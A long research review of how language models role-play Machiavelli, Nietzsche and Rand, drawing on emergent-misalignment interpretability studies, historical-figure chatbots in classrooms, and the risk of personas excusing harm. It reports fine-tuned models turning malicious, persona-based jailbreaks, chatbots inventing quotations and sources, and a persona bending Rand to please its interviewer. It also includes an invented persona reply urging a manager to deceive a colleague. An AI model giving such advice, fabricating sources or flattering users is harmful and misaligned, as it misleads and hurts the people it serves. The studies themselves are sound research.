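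The truth probe may track how likely a statement is rather than whether it is true. The researchers also point out that they trained it on straightforward facts but applied it to discarded theories that still sound plausible. After fine-tuning in character, the personas' false beliefs scored 0.43, almost halfway to "true". Fine-tuning had raised the score by only 0.05, so it must have started at around 0.38. This suggests that the probe did not clearly classify these beliefs as false even before any role-play.

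The personas' beliefs were factual rather than moral because the instructions for writing them excluded anything subjective, unfalsifiable or still debatable. Those instructions rule out Machiavelli's claim that it is safer for a prince to be feared than loved, and nearly all the other views that make him worth using as a persona.

### A feature for villains' speech

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) examined the internal activations of misaligned models without choosing in advance which direction to look for. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers in a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the original model suggested freelance work, while the version trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

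To see what had changed, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and compared each feature's activity before and after fine-tuning. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, adding the feature's direction to the model's activity as it wrote. This left ten features with strong effects on bad behaviour, the strongest of which they call the "toxic persona".

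According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), this feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. The examples include German airmen laughing about firing on a crowd, a schemer in *Harry Potter* fan fiction who plans to trap Harry into marriage, and a man boasting of a system for seducing women. These speakers have no common philosophy, but the surrounding text presents them all as bad people.

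Adding the feature's direction to the original GPT-4o made it give harmful answers in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the misaligned versions reduced their misaligned behavior, almost completely in the model trained on insecure code but less so in the one trained on bad legal advice. Adding the direction led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire could increase factual errors. OpenAI describes steering as a blunt instrument that sometimes makes replies incoherent.

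Two of the findings would make it hard to tell whether this feature is responsible when a Nietzsche persona talks like a comic-book villain. In the version of GPT-4o trained for ChatGPT, the feature is most active on prompts that tell the model to take on an abnormal persona in order to escape its rules. A request to play Nietzsche might activate it because the request resembles those prompts, whatever the model has learned about him. Also, six of the other nine features concern sarcasm, mockery or similar tones. Nietzsche often mocks his opponents, so his prose could resemble the speech of bad characters in tone without expressing the same views.

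### Choosing a bad character, or playing every character badly

Marks and colleagues' persona selection model, which likens a language model to an author and the Assistant to one of its characters, offers an explanation of emergent misalignment. On this account, training on a reply makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. Someone who slips a security flaw into a stranger's program is more likely to be malicious than competent and honest, so training on such replies makes the Assistant more malicious. The change spreads to other behavior because malicious characters also do many other bad things.

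The reasoning resembles Bayes's rule for updating probabilities:

P(character | reply) = P(reply | character) × P(character) ÷ P(reply)

Suppose the Assistant has a 99 percent chance of being honest and a 1 percent chance of being malicious. If honest, it inserts a hidden flaw in one programming task in a thousand; if malicious, it does so in half of them. After one flawed reply, the probability that it is malicious rises to 0.005 ÷ (0.005 + 0.00099), or about 83 percent. Marks and colleagues think it goes too far to treat all fine-tuning as this kind of updating.

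Their account also explains why the harm does not spread when the user in the training examples asks for insecure code. When the user has asked for it, the same reply shows only that the Assistant follows instructions. They compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully. By the same reasoning, training a model to give Nietzsche's harsher opinions should be less likely to corrupt its Assistant if the examples clearly ask for his opinions, though nobody appears to have tested this with his writings.

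OpenAI's feature fits the explanation because it responds to characters in ordinary text and also controls the misaligned Assistant. But Marks and colleagues caution that features a model keeps from its original training may be easier to interpret than those it acquires later, so researchers may be more likely to find the ones that suit the theory.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose a different explanation, which is that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to tell characters apart and keep them consistent. They had four models play 100 ordinary people, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire as each one. The questionnaire scores concern for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. For each persona, the models rated 30 items from 0 to 5, ten times each.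 The researchers repeated this after fine-tuning each model on insecure code and, as a benign control, on secure code. The table gives the results for GPT-4o on this test and on a personality questionnaire.

| | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral questionnaire: answers at either end of the scale | 19% | 48% | 73% |
| Personality questionnaire: answers at either end of the scale | 30% | 27% | 60% |
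| Moral questionnaire: cases where repeated answers differed by four points or more | 0 of 3,000 | 2 of 3,000 | 109 of 3,000 |

More than half of the rise from 19 to 73 percent also occurred after fine-tuning on harmless code. But harmless code did not make answers to the personality questionnaire more extreme, so fine-tuning in general can't explain the whole effect. Across the four models, Costa and Vicente's measure of how well repeated answers agree fell by an average of 75 percent after fine-tuning on insecure code and 60 percent after fine-tuning on secure code. Much of that loss comes from fine-tuning itself, which matters to anyone who fine-tunes a model on a philosopher's books and hopes for a steadier persona.

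They then tested whether playing a villain would produce the same answers as harmful fine-tuning. Before any fine-tuning, three of the models played eight toxic personas, including a corrupt gang enforcer, a ruthless hedge-fund executive and a fanatical purity preacher. These personas scored low on care and fairness, even when they scored at the top of the scale for loyalty, authority or purity. The models misaligned by fine-tuning, answering as themselves, still scored high on care and fairness, and for most of them, scores on the other foundations had also risen. None of the eight villains matched that profile, so the fine-tuning hadn't simply turned the Assistant into one of these characters.

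The prompts largely dictated the villains' scores. The gang enforcer's description, for example, said that he thinks loyalty matters more than fairness. This questionnaire would be a poor test of the three thinkers, because personas with different outlooks could get similar scores. A Machiavelli persona devoted to Florence and willing to deceive its enemies could get much the same profile as the gang enforcer. A Nietzsche persona might score low on care because the model had correctly reproduced his criticism of pity, or because it was playing a brute.

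Costa and Vicente also looked inside one model, Qwen3-235B, as it read prompts for 1,000 personas. They estimated how many separate directions the differences between personas occupied, using the participation ratio:

PR = (sum of λ)² ÷ (sum of λ²)

Each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. The ratio is 10 when variation is spread equally over ten directions and 1 when it is all in one direction. At the last layer, the misaligned model's ratio was 10.5 percent below the original's, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than the control's. Averaged over all layers, the difference from the control was half a percentage point. The researchers trained each version once, so the result only modestly supports the idea that harmful fine-tuning makes a model's characters more alike. If it does, the model's versions of Nietzsche and Machiavelli could become more similar without the model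 becoming more hostile to either.

### Distance from the Assistant

A model playing Machiavelli might also keep some of the Assistant's habits. Lu and colleagues found a way to measure how far a role moves a model from its default persona. For each of three models, they collected 1,200 replies per role and averaged the model's activity over the replies that fit the role. They did the same for the default Assistant. They then subtracted the average of the roles from the Assistant's average to get a direction they call the Assistant axis.

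The axis closely matches the main way the roles differ. Evaluators, consultants and reviewers lie near the Assistant's end, while ghosts, hermits and bards lie near the other. Models already had a similar axis before post-training, and it favoured helpful human types such as therapists and consultants.

Across all the roles, a persona's distance from the Assistant correlated only moderately with harmful replies, between 0.39 and 0.52. In one of the models, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon more often led the model to comply with harmful requests. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, attributes the added risk of distant personas to the model moving away from the safeguards that post-training attached to the Assistant. On that account, a distant persona could behave harmfully but would not necessarily do so.

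Several traits at the far end of the axis concern manner, such as being dramatic, enigmatic or subversive, and these three all describe Nietzsche's prose. A model playing him would probably move away from the Assistant because of style alone. Lu and colleagues found that asking for a particular author's voice tends to have this effect. When they pushed three models very far from the Assistant, two became mystical and theatrical whatever the role. So if a model playing Nietzsche spoke only in dramatic prophecies, the cause might be this general tendency more than anything it learned from *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*.

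Steering models the other way, towards the Assistant, came close to sanitising their characters. Llama 3.3 70B, playing an environmental extremist, at first recommended vandalism and cyberattacks. After steering, it recommended boycotts and reports to regulators. In another test, the researchers limited how far Qwen 3 32B could move from the Assistant's usual range. It still accepted the part of an insider trader but refused the user's requests or offered ethical alternatives. The role remained but its values changed. A Machiavelli altered in this way would still talk about princes but would recommend open dialogue.

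This is the desired result for a company that wants to prevent cyberattacks, but it also suggests a way to test whether the Assistant is softening the Machiavelli persona. A researcher could steer the model gradually away from the Assistant and see whether Machiavelli's actual conditions and conclusions return before the output becomes theatrical nonsense. Lu and colleagues did not include named philosophers. They also acknowledge that none of their models was among the most capable, and that a single straight line probably can't capture everything about the Assistant.

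### From the kind of speaker to a doctrine

These findings indicate that models represent villains as a kind of speaker. Because popular writing often treats Nietzsche as a villain, models might also store his moral philosophy with villainy, but the evidence falls well short of showing that they do.

OpenAI's researchers found the toxic persona by looking for features that rose in misaligned models. That search could reveal what controls bad advice, but it was not designed to find where a model represents a theory of value. A feature may respond to a cruel speaker without responding to a philosopher's reasons against pity. Researchers at Anthropic have found similar patterns for character traits, which they call persona vectors. Marks and colleagues report that the "evil" vector breaks down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. These are kinds of behaviour,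 not the view that different people need different moralities.

Even the changes that come with emergent misalignment vary with the kind of claim. Sturgeon and colleagues applied truth probes to some moral statements after the harmful fine-tuning. In Llama, probe scores rose by 0.29 for statements denying historical atrocities but by only 0.03 for statements endorsing violence. The statements about betrayal included one close to the caricature of Machiavelli, that one should break promises to friends when keeping them is inconvenient. Scores for the betrayal statements rose by 0.13 in Llama but fell by 0.07 in Qwen 3 8B, so the harmful training did not push them in a consistent direction.

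Moral statements also pose a problem for a truth probe. A model wrote the statements and labelled one of each pair true, including the claim that torture is reprehensible in all circumstances. Many people would agree with that claim, but a philosopher who allows a rare exception has not made the same kind of mistake as someone who says Paris is in Germany. A probe for whether Nietzsche would accept a claim, like the one that separated Darwin's errors from other errors, would not require researchers to decide which morality is correct.

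This evidence also doesn't show that models represent Nietzsche's doctrine separately from villainy. Nobody appears to have measured the toxic persona feature on his writings. If it did respond to them, the cause could be his argument, his mocking tone, his name or the request to play him, and each would need a different fix.

### An experiment that could decide

A research team could separate these causes by comparing a model's activity on Nietzsche's own text, on hostile summaries of it, and on villains' speech about the same subjects. The team would need an open model, and could find its equivalent of the toxic persona by comparing the model before and after harmful fine-tuning, as Wang and colleagues did. In the first stage, the model would only read the passages, so that a request for role-play could not affect the result.

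The passages should come in matched sets. For section 103 of *Daybreak*, on acts called immoral, a plain rewording might be "Many acts that people condemn are worth avoiding, though not for the reasons people usually give." A hostile summary would be "He thought that the strong may do as they please," and a villain might say, "Rules are for people too weak to break them." All three lines are invented. Each set would also need a neutral passage on the same subject. Scholars would check the rewordings, and the team would discard any that the model could still identify as Nietzsche's.

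Let a be the average activity of the villain feature on one type of passage. A score for its resemblance to villains' speech would be

resemblance = [a(passage) − a(neutral)] ÷ [a(villain) − a(neutral)]

The table shows the scores each explanation predicts. A score of 0 means the feature responds as it does to neutral text, and a score of 1 means it responds as it does to a villain. Only the text for the second column of scores includes Nietzsche's name.

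| What triggers the feature | Plain rewording | Plain rewording with his name | Original wording | Hostile summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His doctrine | High | High | High | High |
| His name | Low | High | Low | Low |
| His tone | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Other people's version of him | Low | Low | Low | High |

More than one explanation could be right, in which case the scores would be mixed. Fierce sermons by conventional Christians would be another check on tone, because they share Nietzsche's vehemence but reject his conclusions.

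High activity would still not prove that the feature affects what a Nietzsche persona says. In the second stage, the team would ask the model to play Nietzsche and subtract the feature's direction as it answered. Scholars would score the answers for how well they matched his doctrines, without knowing which came from the steered model. If the persona regained his limits and kept his attack on conventional morality, the feature had been causing the caricature. If it began to preach equal human worth, subtracting the villain feature had also removed part of Nietzsche's outlook, which would mean that the two overlap in the model. The team should also subtract random directions of the same size, since any large disturbance can spoil an answer.

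Some overlap would be accurate, since a feature for villains' speech could reasonably respond to the line in *The Antichrist* about helping the weak to perish, however it is worded. The team should therefore score each claim separately. If the feature responded to that line but not to the passage from *Daybreak*, the model would be distinguishing between things Nietzsche actually wrote. An equal response to both would mean that the model had lost the distinction, and its persona would probably lose it too. The same design would work for Machiavelli, comparing the *Discourses* with Marlowe's Machevill, and for Rand, whose condemnation of predators should score low if the model has learned her doctrine and not just the word "selfishness".

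## What historical-figure chatbots have said in classrooms and apps

Nobody appears to have run such an experiment, but companies have offered chatbots of historical figures to schools and the public since at least 2023, and users have published some of the replies. Two of the published conversations are with a simulated Ayn Rand, one of the three thinkers, so they are direct evidence of how chatbots portray her. The other cases involve Nazi officials, a Holocaust victim and other historical figures, and are only indirect evidence for Machiavelli and Nietzsche.

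### Apologetic Nazis and a forgiving Anne Frank

In January 2023, software engineer Sidhant Chadda launched Historical Figures Chat, an app that used GPT-3 to imitate more than 20,000 people. In The Washington Post's *AI Chatbot Mimics Anyone in History*, the app's Heinrich Himmler, asked about his legacy, says that his actions "went much further than I intended" and that he has come to regret them. The real Himmler, who ran the SS, told its generals in 1943 that the murder of the Jews was a glorious page in their history.

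Zane Cooper, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, asked the app's Henry Ford about his antisemitism. The Forward's *Artificial intelligence chat app lets you talk to virtual high-ranking Nazis* reports that the persona denied hating Jews and called the anti-Jewish articles Ford had published "wrong and offensive". The Washington Post quotes another reply, which blamed Ford's reputation on "a few isolated incidents". Cooper complained that the app gave remorse to people who had never shown any. Ford, however, did sign a public apology in 1927 while settling a libel suit. Historians doubt he meant it, and in 1938 he accepted a medal from Hitler's government. A faithful persona could mention the apology, but it could not describe years of articles in Ford's own newspaper as isolated incidents.

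These replies are sanitised, whereas an amoral caricature of Himmler would have boasted. They are also flat, and Cooper said it was as if all the ghosts had "hired the same PR consultants". The developer acknowledged on Reddit that GPT-3 flagged controversial content, which may partly explain the replies. But he did not publish the app's prompt, which may have included an instruction to be polite that could have had the same effect.

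The Anne Frank case is better documented because SchoolAI, the Utah company behind the chatbot, described its prompt. SchoolAI sells chatbots that teachers set up for their classes. In January 2025 Henrik Schönemann, a historian in Berlin, tried its Anne Frank persona and found that it avoided blaming the Nazis for her death. Wilkins, in *Schools Using AI Emulation of Anne Frank*, quotes one reply that began "Instead of focusing on blame" and then recommended learning from the past. Schönemann called the chatbot "a kind of grave-robbing" and said that it violated every premise of Holocaust education.

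SchoolAI's *Strengthening ethical AI in classrooms* (2025) explains that the prompt told the Anne Frank persona to keep its answers short, stay in character and stick to the lesson's theme. When asked "Who killed you?", the persona had replied that she died of illness in a concentration camp, and then suggested focusing on a better future. The length limit might explain missing detail, but naming the Nazis would have taken no more words than changing the subject. A persona that stayed in character should have assigned more blame, since Frank wrote in her diary in October 1942 that there were no greater enemies in the world than Germans and Jews. The instruction to stick to the theme could explain the change of subject, and so could the habits of the model's default Assistant.

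SchoolAI then changed its prompts. The new reply gives the place and date of Frank's death, and a note in brackets, outside the character's speech, names the Nazi regime. The persona then adds that "despite the tragedy" she believed in the goodness of people. This refers to a famous diary entry of July 1944, in which Frank goes on to describe the world turning into a wilderness and the approaching thunder that will destroy her and others too. The revised reply gets the history right, but like popular quotations of Machiavelli, it still keeps the memorable line and drops what follows.

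### Why these cases do not give a rate

One transcript proves that a product can produce such a reply, but it can't be used to estimate how often it does. Cooper started with Ford's antisemitism because he expected the app to fail there. He assumed that a question about the assembly line would get a stock answer, which would not have made the news. The writer Douglas Rushkoff told Popular Science, in *‘Historical’ AI chatbots aren’t just inaccurate—they are dangerous*, that the app's selection of characters seemed designed more to generate news than to give people a direct experience of Hitler.

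Chatbots can also fail on less provocative questions. *We Asked an Obama Chatbot About the President’s Education Record* (Klein, 2023) describes a reporter's test of a Character.AI persona on a subject she knew well, and the persona got a lot wrong. But this was again one reporter with one chatbot, and estimating a rate would take many runs of the same question. If a tester asked a Himmler persona about its legacy 100 times and it never apologised, the tester could be about 95 percent confident that it apologises less than 3 percent of the time. None of these reports includes such a count, and GPT-3 is much less capable than the models that run such apps today.

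### Two conversations with Ayn Rand

In February 2023, Marcos Lopez interviewed ChatGPT as Ayn Rand for America's Future, a group for young activists in what it calls the liberty movement. *An Interview with Ayn Rand in 2023* (Lopez, 2023) gets the core of her ethics right and does not present her as the amoral egoist of her reputation. The persona defines self-interest as acting for one's own long-term benefit while respecting other people's rights, and denies that this permits trampling on others.

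The mistakes all make Rand more agreeable. The persona says that people mistake self-interest for "selfishness, greed and disregard for others". Rand did reject greed at other people's expense, but she deliberately kept the word "selfishness". The persona also advises activists to be open-minded and to debate opponents respectfully. In her 1974 essay "Philosophical Detection", Rand called the advice to keep an open mind a dangerous catchphrase. She recommended an active mind instead, one that examines ideas critically and reaches firm conclusions.

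The Ayn Rand chatbot's list of three books for activists includes Friedrich Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom*. Hayek defended free markets but accepted some welfare provision. In a 1946 letter, Rand called him "real poison" and an example of "our most pernicious enemy". The model may have relied on an association between two famous opponents of socialism, much as the simulated logicians in Shi and Haupt's study became believers in logicism.

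The persona's friendliest answer is about young activists in general. In her essay on that subject, "What Can One Do?" (1972), Rand told readers not to join the wrong ideological movements and gave libertarian "hippies" as an example. The persona encouraged Lopez's readers but gave no such warning. A model trained to be helpful could easily adapt its portrayal of Rand to suit its interviewers, although a single interview can't establish that this happened.

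The second Rand is much less accommodating. Steven Tepper, the president of Hamilton College in New York State, had been reading Rand's essays on capitalism and expected to disagree with them. In *My Conversation with AI's Ayn Rand* (2025), he describes arguing for 90 minutes with Claude 3.5 in her role. At the end it refused to compromise, as she would have. When he defended a government mission to the moon, the persona replied that some men's dream of reaching the moon gives them no right to make others pay for it. When he raised vaccines and clean water, it said there is no such thing as public health, only individuals, which closely follows Rand's claim that "the public" is merely a number of individuals.

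The persona's published reply only partly matches Rand's writings. Rand attended the launch of Apollo 11 and celebrated the flight in a 1969 essay as a triumph of human reason. In the same essay, she said that governments should not run space projects, except for their military aspects, where she thought government involvement was mandatory. The reply includes her principle but omits the exception and her admiration for the flight.

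The Rand persona also named the transcontinental railroad as an achievement of private individuals "working through voluntary contracts, not government force". Congress had subsidised the first such railroad with land grants and loans. Rand knew this, and in *Capitalism: The Unknown Ideal* she contrasted the scandals of the subsidised lines with the success of James J. Hill's Great Northern, which had no federal help. The persona presented her example of what goes wrong with subsidies as an example of free enterprise. Its modern example, SpaceX, also grew with the help of large government contracts.

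Tepper was impressed by the chatbot's style and arguments. He sent the whole exchange to a philosophy professor at Hamilton, who thought the chatbot argued like a robot and relied on rhetoric instead of sound argument. In the exchanges Tepper published, the persona repeatedly asserts that individuals have rights but never explains why. Rand justified these rights by arguing that a being who survives by reason needs the freedom to act on its own judgement.

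Lopez asked friendly questions and Tepper started an argument. That alone could explain the difference, so Claude's firmness should not be credited to a newer or better model. Both conversations are evidence against the idea that models can only portray Rand as amoral.

### Rand described from memory

A model describing Rand in the third person has no role to keep up, so it may make different mistakes. LLMpedia is an online encyclopedia that language models write from memory. Its entry on Rand, by DeepSeek V3.2, summarises her philosophy well, stating that she made one's own happiness the moral purpose of life, thought altruism destructive and wanted a government limited to protecting rights. The errors concern people and dates. The entry connects her later years with the Ayn Rand Institute, which opened three years after she died. It also lists William F. Buckley Jr. among her critics "from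 the left", although he founded *National Review*, the conservative magazine that published Whittaker Chambers's attack on *Atlas Shrugged*.

Llama 3.3 70B's entry is much worse. It lists Kant as an influence on Rand, who called him the most evil man in history. It also says that she was drawn to Karl Marx's ideas as a student and that she considered altruism a form of moral relativism. She actually objected to altruism because it sets a definite standard of the good, self-sacrifice, which she thought was terrible.

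Llama's entry also lists Hayek as an influence, an association ChatGPT made when speaking as Rand. Otherwise, the personas mostly softened Rand's manner or dropped qualifications, while the entries got her relations with other people wrong, and Llama's also misstated a doctrine. DeepSeek plainly reported her "endorsement of selfishness", while ChatGPT, speaking as Rand, rejected the word. Reporting an unpopular view may be easier for a model than asserting it in the first person.

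These are four different models, so the contrast may come from the models and not from the task. LLMpedia's format may also encourage long lists of names, because it takes subjects for new articles from the names in old ones. A fair comparison would have the same model write an entry on Rand, then play her and answer questions about the same points.

### Visitors to Vienna in 1936

An exhibition in Vienna in 2025 collected far more material than any of these reports. *ROBOPSY PL[AI]* (Jahrmann, Brandstetter and Glasauer, 2025) describes the game shown there, in which a language model plays the narrator and every character except the player's, a time traveller. The player arrives in June 1936 to find out why Moritz Schlick, founder of the Vienna Circle of philosophers, was about to die. Johann Nelböck, a former student, shot him that month. Visitors chose one of five models, including GPT-4o,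 DeepSeek-Chat and Llama 3.1, and at each turn pressed a button to pick one of four actions. An earlier version let players type freely, but the models judged everything they tried a success, including one researcher's attempt to overthrow the Austrian government single-handed.

Historians still argue about why Nelböck killed Schlick. He had a diagnosis of schizophrenia and a personal grudge, but at his trial he claimed to have acted against a "treacherous Jewish philosophy", and one later philosopher argued that Schlick's right-wing enemies had manipulated him. In a game run by ChatGPT, right-wing ideology was prominent. When Jahrmann and colleagues gave the record of that game to Grok and Mistral and asked whether it was accurate, both models played down politics and stressed Nelböck's mental state. The researchers regard this as evidence that the models imitate a kind of history that checks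 facts and avoids interpretation. But the game's prompt had told ChatGPT to include political events, and Grok and Mistral had a different task, so the instructions may explain much of the disagreement.

*Analysing Historical Distortion in Large Language Model Roleplay* (Glasauer, Jahrmann and Brandstetter, 2026) examined the 79 longest of 206 recorded roleplay games set in Vienna. Of the 24 real people who appeared in the stories under their full names, only eight could have been in the city at the time. Llama's introductions to the game also described Paul von Hindenburg, the German president, as recovering his health, although he had died two years earlier.

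The games show no general tendency to sanitise. A program that scores the emotional tone of words rated the wording of whole games as slightly positive on average for the two GPT-4o models and negative for the other three, although these scores measure cheerfulness rather than honesty about fascism. One player's experience is also evidence that the model did not make every extremist repent. The young woman said that the game had drawn her into the role of a Nazi group's leader before she noticed, that she could not get out of it, and that she felt it had given her "false memories".

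### A diary that the chatbots had never read

Jordan Sand, who teaches Japanese history at Georgetown University, complains more broadly that chatbots replace the voices of the past with whatever most people have written about it. His students read an extract from the diary of Setsuko S., a 16-year-old who wrote about the fall of Saipan in August 1944. She was in the Japanese countryside and knew about it only from newspapers. In the entry, which she wrote as schoolwork, she praises the civilians who killed themselves and hopes that she will be no weaker. Sand translated the extract from a privately printed book, and it is not online.

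In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (2026), Sand asked three chatbots what Setsuko said about Saipan. DeepSeek replied that it knew of no record of her saying anything about it. ChatGPT invented quotations. Gemini Pro made her a typist on the island during the battle, gave her an opening line from an unidentified soldier's diary, and described her progress from pride and duty to "profound disillusionment". When Sand asked for sources, ChatGPT and Gemini Pro elaborated on what they had made up.

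Sand attributes this to a "lowest common denominator". Most English writing that connects Japan with Saipan is about the battle, so Gemini placed a Japanese woman with a diary in the middle of it. Gemini also sanitised her outlook, although Sand was not asking for role-play. The real girl hoped to be worthy of the suicides, while Gemini's character became disillusioned with the war, as a modern reader would want.

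Sand suspects that invention is fundamental to the design of generative AI, but he hesitates to generalise from one quick search. DeepSeek's answer shows that a chatbot can at least admit ignorance. The diary is also an extreme case because the models had probably never processed it. With Machiavelli, the greater danger is that a student will settle for a fluent summary instead of reading *The Prince*.

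### The case teachers make

Some products try to base their personas' answers on the original texts. The Digital Orientalist's *Voices from the Past* (2025) describes HistFig, a system at Lingnan University in Hong Kong whose personas of Mao Zedong, Lu Xun and other Chinese figures retrieve passages from their writings before answering. Humy.ai, which offers more than 1,200 historical figures, claims in *Social Studies AI Platform for K-12 Teachers* that its university users can open the source page for every quotation. Students could then check whether the persona had left out a condition in the original.

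Teachers who like these tools mostly talk about student interest. Heather Brown, a primary school teacher in Illinois, told Education Week (2025) that she hated history as a child and did not want her pupils to feel the same. She used AI to enliven an assignment in which they research a historical figure and dress up as that person. Teachers who answered SchoolAI's questions said that students loved the conversations. These teachers found the personas "mostly accurate" but sometimes wanted more detail and direct citations.

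Students in a course at Hamilton build chatbot personas of the American founders themselves. They read political philosophers, argue in the founders' roles and then supply a chatbot with texts from the course. One team wanted its Benjamin Franklin to provoke Alexander Hamilton, so it gave the chatbot documents about affairs and embezzlement. Anabelle Krawitz, who gave her James Madison the *Federalist Papers*, said the exercise showed her how people can predispose a chatbot by choosing what to give it. The instructions for George Washington, for example, call him "the embodiment of temperance, honor, and resolution", so any model that followed them would produce a flattering portrait.

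Other educators want AI kept out of such work. Schwartz (2026) reports in *In Social Studies, Does AI Shortcut Historical Thinking?* that a national student history contest has banned the use of AI tools to brainstorm or produce entries.

Few studies have measured how much students learn. *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in History Education*, a systematic review, found 18 empirical studies, most of which used qualitative or mixed methods. In *Mirroring the Past* (2026), 36 people watched recorded history lessons, some presented by an AI-generated ancestor with the viewer's own face and voice and others by a presenter who did not resemble them. The ancestor was not a chatbot, but the study tested an idea that also motivates historical-figure chatbots, that a personal encounter makes history easier to learn. Viewers felt more absorbed in the ancestor's story and closer to the ancestor,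 but they scored lower on a quiz afterwards. Interviews suggested that the novelty and strangeness of seeing their double could distract them from the history.

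## When a thinker's name is used to excuse harm

A persona that softens a thinker teaches bad history. A persona that makes the thinker more ruthless could do something worse, by giving a user an excuse to harm somebody. That would take four steps:

1. A user asks a thinker with a ruthless reputation about something he wants to do.
2. The model states the thinker's doctrine without its limits.
3. The user accepts the answer as a justification.
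4. He then does harm that he would not otherwise have done.

Nobody appears to have tested the whole chain for Machiavelli, Nietzsche or Rand, but people made such excuses before chatbots existed. In 1924 Nathan Leopold and Richard Loeb, two wealthy students in Chicago, murdered a fourteen-year-old boy. Leopold admired Nietzsche and had written to Loeb that a superman's superior qualities exempt him from ordinary laws. Their lawyer, Clarence Darrow, told the judge that it was hardly fair to hang a nineteen-year-old for the philosophy his university had taught him. Darrow had reason to exaggerate the influence of a book because he was trying to save his clients from execution, and nobody can know whether Leopold would have killed if he had never read Nietzsche.

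The same uncertainty affects any estimate of the harm a persona does. Suppose 1,000 managers ask a Machiavelli persona whether to deceive a colleague. It leaves out the limits for 400 of them, and 100 of those accept the answer as a justification. If 30 of the 100 deceive the colleague, but 25 would have done so anyway, the persona has caused five deceptions. These figures are invented, and real ones could be much higher or close to zero.

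### A manager asks Machiavelli

Suppose one of those managers and a colleague both want money for a new post, and he is thinking of telling the colleague that applications close a week later than they do. The persona might give a reply like this invented one: "A wise prince never keeps faith when doing so would hurt him. Give your rival the false date and regret nothing. Men are so simple that a deceiver will always find someone to deceive."

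The last sentence closely follows chapter 18 of *The Prince*, but the reply misrepresents Machiavelli because it leaves out his conditions for breaking a promise and treats an office as if it were a state. In the same chapter, he writes that people can fight by laws or by force, that laws are the human way, and that a prince must also learn the animal way because laws are often not enough. But the manager works in a company with rules and a superior who can enforce them. In the *Discourses* (book 3, chapter 40), Machiavelli calls fraud detestable in everything except war, where he thinks it glorious. He adds that even in war, breaking one's word may win a kingdom but never glory.

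A reply that kept the setting and limits of Machiavelli's advice might be: "I wrote for rulers who would lose their states if they alone kept faith, whereas you may lose a clerk. You also have a superior who can judge between you and your colleague, so I would put your case to him. I praised fraud in war and called it detestable elsewhere. And if your colleague finds you out, you will have made an enemy for the sake of one week." This Machiavelli doesn't claim that honesty is always advantageous, though his last reason does appeal to advantage.

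Some scholars might find even that reply too severe. In Machiavelli's comedy *The Mandrake*, a young man tricks a foolish husband in order to sleep with his wife, and everyone ends up content. A grader could therefore accept a persona that was amused by the manager's trick, but not one that told him *The Prince* recommends it.

Restoring the limits would not always restrain the user. The manager could reply that his colleague has already lied to him twice and that the company will collapse without the new post. A model as pliable as the one De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained might accept both claims and validly conclude from them that deception is justified. A careful persona would first ask whether the claims were true. The limits also differ between thinkers. A faithful Rand would refuse to cheat the colleague, but a faithful Nietzsche would sometimes say things that a cruel person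 could use with little editing.

### Does the model leave out the limits?

Some users trying to get a chatbot to ignore its rules have named it after Machiavelli. This shows that his reputation attracts people who want a model without scruples, but not how often anyone asks such a chatbot to justify a real decision.

*Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) showed that a persona could make a model more offensive. It assigned ChatGPT personas, many of them historical figures, and scored the replies for toxicity, meaning rude, hateful or threatening language. Toxicity rose by up to six times, depending on the persona. Personas other than tyrants also produced toxic replies, with journalists averaging 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1 and sportspeople 0.24. Scores varied widely among personas of the same type, and male personas produced more toxic replies than female ones.

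That version of ChatGPT is now very old, and nobody appears to have published the same measurement for current models. Later research on other models is mixed. Lu and colleagues found that harmful replies were somewhat more common when models adopted personas far from the Assistant, but other tests found that models play villains poorly.

Toxicity is also a poor measure of this danger. The reply about the false date contains no insult or threat, and a calm, learned tone might make it a better excuse. The existing transcripts are too few to show how often a Machiavelli persona omits the limits. Buchner's Machiavelli agent debated only public policy, so nobody asked it to approve a private wrong. Both published Rand personas insisted on other people's rights.

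### Do people take on a model's moral outlook?

There is better evidence that a model's arguments can change what people think is right. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, as Kant would, and the other from the consequences for everyone, as Bentham would. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

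Half of the dilemmas set rules against consequences, because harming someone would produce the better outcome. In the other half, the harm would achieve too little to be worth it, so both ways of thinking reject it. Comparing the two halves gives a separate score for each way of thinking. If A is the share of the agreeing dilemmas in which a person rejects the harm, and B is the share of the conflicting ones, then

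concern for consequences = A − B

concern for rules = B ÷ (1 − A + B)

Someone who rejects the harm in 90 percent of the agreeing dilemmas and 50 percent of the conflicting ones scores 0.4 for consequences and about 0.83 for rules.

Each chatbot raised the score for its own way of thinking and left the other score roughly unchanged. The table gives the gap between the two groups in standard deviations.

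| Gap between the two groups | Straight after the conversations | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for rules | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Concern for consequences | 0.98 | 0.73 |

These are large effects. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the rules group would score higher on rules than a random person from the other group about 74 percent of the time immediately afterwards, and 65 percent of the time two weeks later. With no effect, the figure would be 50 percent.

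Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the arguments. But people judged the same 20 dilemmas every time, so they may have remembered their verdicts instead. The researchers chose a two-week delay partly to reduce this problem, but new dilemmas would have been a better check.

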